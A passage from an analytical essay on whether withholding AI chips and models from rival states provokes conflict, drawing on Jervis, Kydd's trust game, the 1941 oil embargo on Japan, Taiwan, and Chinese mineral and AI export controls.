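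Good behaviour under such an arrangement is evidence that the incentives work, and it may stop when the incentives end. A supplier learns more about a customer's intentions when the customer keeps a promise it could have broken with little to lose and little risk of detection, but the supplier is least likely to observe those cases.

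## How withholding can provoke retaliation or conflict

Withholding compute from a rival can also make the rival more dangerous. A government that loses access may retaliate against the supplier's country. Or it may conclude that the supplier's government wants to keep it weak, and prepare for a conflict it would otherwise have avoided.

### Two opposite mistakes

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) contrasts two models of how wars start. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how firmly others will resist, so concessions encourage it to attack. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility and responds with more of its own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A chip ban could therefore help prevent a war with an aggressive state but help cause one with a state that mainly wants security.

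Jervis argues that people who disagree about which model of conflict to use mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants. A supplier that doesn't know the rival's intentions therefore can't rely on these models to decide what to do.

Jervis thinks governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own aims are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, as American troops approached China's border, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would enter the Korean War, because he believed the Chinese understood that the troops were no threat to them. When China did enter the war, American leaders blamed its hostility to the United States.

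Richard Perle, later a senior US defence official, argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, it would only have wasted some money. The threshold rule in an earlier section rests on a similar assumption, that the only harm in refusing a benign customer is the lost benefit, B.

Suppose instead that refusal turns 5% of benign states hostile, and that each of these then does 50 units of harm by other means. With B at 1, the expected harm from refusing a benign state is now 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.5 units. If a hostile state would do 50 units of harm with the supply and has no substitute, the threshold for refusing rises from about 2% to 6.5%.

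### The trust game

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models how mistrust can keep two states from cooperating. Each state knows its own aims but not the other's, and each chooses whether to arm or hold back. A trustworthy state gets these payoffs, in the proportions that Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, used to test the game:

| | The other state holds back | The other state arms |
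|---|---:|---:|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It arms | 2 | 1 |

An untrustworthy state gets 3 for arming alone and only 2 for mutual restraint, so it always does better by arming. Let t be the chance that the other state is trustworthy, and suppose trustworthy states hold back. A trustworthy state can expect 3t from holding back and 2t + (1 − t) = 1 + t from arming. It should hold back only if t is at least 50%.

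Refusing to supply chips can push t below that line. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 60% chance that the United States is trustworthy. They expect a trustworthy United States to refuse them advanced chips half the time and an untrustworthy one to refuse 90% of the time. After a refusal, their trust falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.36), or 45%, so China should arm even if it only wants security. But if they expected a trustworthy United States to refuse 80% of the time, their trust would fall only to 57%, so China should still hold back.

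The damage from a refusal depends partly on the reason for it. If an American developer refuses to help anyone, including Americans, design a pathogen, Chinese officials learn little about American attitudes to China. They learn more when the US government says it wants to keep China's total compute below America's.

Trust matters less to people who think each side wants to win the AI race whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. A state with these payoffs should race even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back.

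Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view because they think it overestimates the prize and omits dangers that racing poses even to the winner, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a war. If those dangers reduced the value of racing while the other state holds back to below 3, two states that trusted each other could both do better by holding back.

### Fear of future weakness

Even states that understand each other perfectly may fight if the balance of power is shifting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain this as a commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger, it has little reason to keep the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

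Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide an income of 100 a year. The declining state expects 50 a year if it fights now, after allowing for the damage and the chance of losing. If it waits, it will be so weak that it can get only 20 a year from next year. Even if the rising state gave it the whole 100 this year, the declining state would get 280 over ten years by waiting, compared with 500 by fighting.

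Refusing chips to a country can raise the risk of conflict by making that country expect to fall behind. It can also lower the risk if the supplier's country is the one that fears being overtaken. American supporters of chip controls worry about China's rise, but Chinese leaders may worry that AI will give the United States a permanent lead.

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that trade encourages peace when leaders expect it to continue, but that a state that depends on imports becomes more willing to fight when it expects to lose them. A country that still gets chips might therefore react badly to signs that its supplier plans to cut it off.

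Copeland finds support for the theory in about 87% of cases drawn from great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991. Benjamin Fordham disputes this figure in a discussion of Copeland's book (McAllister, Fordham et al., 2016). Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, which leaves out great powers that stayed at peace, such as the United States and Britain after 1896. The study therefore can't show how often states that expect to lose trade remain peaceful. Fordham still thinks it sensible to study what leaders expect from future trade.

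### The 1941 oil embargo

The American oil embargo on Japan is probably the best-known case of a state going to war after a supplier cut it off. In July 1941 Japan, which had been fighting in China for four years, occupied southern Indochina. From there it could attack Malaya, Singapore and the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped.

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that the U.S. oil embargo deprived Japan of 80% of the oil it needed. The United States wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China before it would restore trade. Japan instead decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and in December 1941 it attacked Pearl Harbor to protect that campaign.

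American officials had expected the pressure to restrain Japan. Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, said that no rational Japanese person could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Some Japanese leaders also expected disaster. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had warned in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. But Record argues that Japan's leaders saw the alternatives to war as economic suffocation or giving up their empire, and thought their position would only get worse.

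In the previous section's formula, the embargo made L, the loss from being cut off, enormous. But Japan's leaders thought giving up China would be even worse, so C, the loss from complying, was larger than L.

Scholars disagree about whether the embargo caused the war. Record says the embargo provoked Japan, but that Japanese aggression was the root cause of the war, which was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. Jervis doesn't consider the case a spiral, because Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its domination of China, and the United States preferred fighting to letting Japan succeed. On that view, the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed.

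Fordham suggests that domestic politics also mattered. Assassinations and other pressures had helped put uncompromising people in charge of Japan, and different leaders might have decided differently. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, ask why Japan attacked the West when theories of preventive war usually predict that the leading country will attack the one catching up. They argue that the weaker country may strike first if it depends on vital imports that the leader could block.

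It is also unclear whether President Roosevelt wanted a full embargo. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate and part of a long-standing American policy. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Roosevelt meant to keep licensing oil, but a committee dominated by Acheson controlled the licences while the president and other senior officials were away. Acheson favoured a complete freeze and claimed it would not provoke war. If this account is right, officials can turn a limited restriction into a total one by not approving licences.

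The American oil embargo on Japan is good evidence that economic pressure can lead a country to attack sooner, but weaker evidence that continuing to supply Japan would have kept the peace. More American oil would also have helped Japan fight in China.

Losing access to chips is less urgent than losing oil. Japan's ships and aircraft used up its oil reserves, so every month of waiting weakened its forces. Chips keep working for years, and China's compute is still growing despite the controls. China's government therefore has less reason to act quickly than Japan's did, unless it believes AI is about to give the United States a decisive advantage.

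### Sabotage to stop a bid for dominance

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether a country with much more powerful AI than anyone else could defeat its rivals without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Patell and Guest doubt that this will be technically possible, but rivals could start a war because they believe it is. Private ownership of the leading laboratories might not reassure them. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat top players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

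In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate AI. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on its training runs. If those failed, they could attack its data centres or their power supplies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it could deter states from seeking dominance.

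Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. A rival would first have to notice the bid. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a rival could easily miss a better training method, which could matter as much as another 100,000 chips. Even if intelligence agencies located every data centre, they would struggle to learn what the chips inside were doing.

The states would also need to agree on what would justify an attack. AI improves gradually, without any obvious equivalent of a missile launch. A government that waits for clear evidence of a bid for dominance may be too late to stop it, while one that acts on early signs may attack a company training an ordinary commercial model. If a government keeps its threshold secret, its rival won't know what to avoid.

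An attack on data centres could escalate. The country that was attacked may not believe that its enemy plans to stop there. If developers have copies of their models elsewhere, the attack may delay them by only a few months, so the attacker would have to choose between striking again and accepting failure.

These objections are serious for physical attacks. Covert sabotage is more plausible, since the attacker can deny it and do less damage. But it is a weaker deterrent, because the target may mistake it for an accident or simply repair its systems.

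Patell and Guest note that experts' estimates of the risk of preventive conflict vary widely, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang near the top of the range. Chip controls increase the risk if they convince a rival that it will fall permanently behind. A rival that expects to remain a few months behind has much less reason to attack. Controls designed to secure the largest possible lead therefore carry more of this risk than controls designed to keep chips from a particular army or criminal group.

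### Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so chip controls might also affect the risk of a war over Taiwan. Under the "silicon shield" argument, China has a reason not to attack because a war would stop the supply of chips it needs. China has less to lose by attacking if the United States has already cut it off from the best chips.

Controls may also give China a reason to damage Taiwan's chip factories. If American companies get most of the advanced chips made there, a blockade or bombing campaign would hurt the United States more than China. Capturing the factories would be less useful, because they depend on machines, materials and engineers that foreign suppliers would be unlikely to provide after an invasion.

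Supporters argue that the controls make war less likely by limiting what advanced AI can do for China's armed forces. This argument is plausible mainly for military uses that need a lot of compute.

Neither side can test its argument directly, and both probably exaggerate the importance of AI chips. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone trained a large AI model, and its decision on whether to attack will depend heavily on Taiwanese politics, the military balance and whether it expects the United States to fight. The controls remove one reason not to attack, but China would still lose far more than AI chips in a war, including ordinary chips from Taiwan and much of its foreign trade.

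### Retaliation and hedging

So far, governments have responded to withholding by restricting trade and trying to reduce their dependence on the supplier. The trade restrictions are retaliation, meant to hurt the country that imposed the original restriction, usually so that it will back down, and governments can bargain over them. Reducing dependence protects a country even if the supplier never notices, and a customer that has built or found a substitute may keep it after the supplier relents.

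China's restrictions on mineral exports are the clearest example of retaliation. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many observers saw the ban as a response to President Biden's expansion of chip export controls.

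In April 2025, after President Trump's new tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths, including two that are important for high-performance magnets. Because the controls followed the tariffs, they were not simply a response to the withholding of chips. In October, China added five more rare earths and extended the controls to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used similar rules for semiconductors. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, so it could restrict supplies to foreign magnet makers much as the United States had restricted chip sales to Chinese buyers.

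China paused the December ban and the October controls after Trump and Xi met in the autumn of 2025. In November 2026 it extended both pauses by only two months, until 27 January for the ban and 10 January for the controls. The April licensing rules and a ban on exports to the US military remain in force. This is consistent with China wanting to keep its leverage during negotiations. Its rare-earth controls had already helped it regain access to the H20 chip in 2025.

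China's moves to restrict its own AI models are harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials had spent the month before 8 July discussing such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). They also considered making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology. The talks overlapped with the June order against Anthropic. Two of the article's sources said the authorities were deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China.

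On 16 October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that reached one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. The compute threshold matches the one in the abandoned US Diffusion Rule. By 20 October, four released Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold, but none had reached the compute threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that compute.

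China's draft AI export curbs look more like protection than retaliation, because they do not single out the United States and would still let foreigners use Chinese models online. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson citing the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. American officials give similar reasons for their restrictions. ChinaTalk notes that China also wants to protect its companies' intellectual property.

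The draft rules may not stop Chinese developers from publishing their models, since they exempt technology that is already public and promise simpler procedures for open-source exports. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week. But if China did keep its strongest models at home, companies elsewhere would lose an important substitute for American ones.

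### Other countries look for alternatives

Anthropic's customers in India lost access to its best models in June, although nobody had accused their country of anything. In Business Standard, the lawyer Thomas Vallianeth called model access "a supply-chain risk" and advised Indian businesses to use suppliers from several regions, train small models and run open-weight models on their own machines. Another lawyer, Mozammil Ahmad, suggested that India could attract business by offering more reliable access than the United States or China. These are commentators' recommendations and don't show what India's government had done.

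China's draft export controls complicate this advice because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that the rules could make future releases less certain for Indian businesses. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but it may not get the next version.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can solve the problem by training their own leading models, because the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Over five years, that would multiply the cost by between 32 and about 525. They instead recommend a mixture of negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open-weight models as a backup, sharing resources with neighbouring countries, and improving ordinary computer security.

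Nothing in this list threatens the United States, and American officials could make much of it unnecessary by giving allies notice before cutting off access. If officials treat every attempt at independence as disloyal, they may turn allies' hedging into a real dispute.

### Reassuring a rival while refusing it

Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if a government has misjudged its rival. This means combining firmness with reassurance, which he admits is difficult. A supplier's government could block sales of specific chips, explain why, keep allowing sales of less dangerous ones, and say what would change its decision. It should preferably do this before announcing a ban, because leaders find it harder to back down once they have staked their reputations on a dispute.

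Kydd's model gives some reason for optimism. Two trustworthy states can begin with a smaller exchange before risking a larger one. If the first exchange is too small, an untrustworthy state will cooperate just to get the chance to cheat later. If it is too large, a trustworthy state won't take the risk. With the payoffs given earlier and t below 50%, cooperation reliably identifies a trustworthy state if the stakes of the first exchange, as a multiple of those of the second, are between

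2t and 2t / (1 − 2t)

If t is one in three, the first exchange should be worth between about 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. If t is 10%, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25 times. A suitable first exchange exists at any level of trust, but very suspicious governments would have to get its size almost exactly right.

Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Cooperation was most common at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts. But when t was one in three, pairs of trustworthy players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time at those stakes. Governments have more time and better advice than the participants did, but they have much more to lose. The results suggest suspicion can persist even when a good signal is available.

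AI also makes promises harder to believe because, as Patell and Guest point out, a country's present behaviour may reveal little about what it would do with overwhelming power. A public promise is more credible if breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but that damage might seem trivial compared with the gains from dominance. And American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

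Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. Multiplying these gives a 6% risk. If the rival would attack only when the risk exceeded 5%, lowering the last estimate to 30% would reduce the risk to 4.5% and prevent the attack.

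The measures that Patell and Guest discuss include instructions in AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty and limits on what the hardware can do. The rival would need some way to verify either measure, and a government could later replace both the models and the chips. Measures that physically prevent a country from exploiting its lead would be more convincing, but many depend on technology that does not yet exist.

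American developers and officials could address China's fear of Mythos without giving China the model. They could report the flaws that Mythos finds in widely used software to the software's maintainers, including those in China. The United States would lose little by reporting them if it wanted only to defend itself, but it would lose useful ways into Chinese networks if it planned to attack them. Chinese engineers could check that the reported flaws were real, but not that the list was complete. The reports would be more reassuring if they continued when relations were bad, because an American government planning an attack would most want to keep the flaws secret then.
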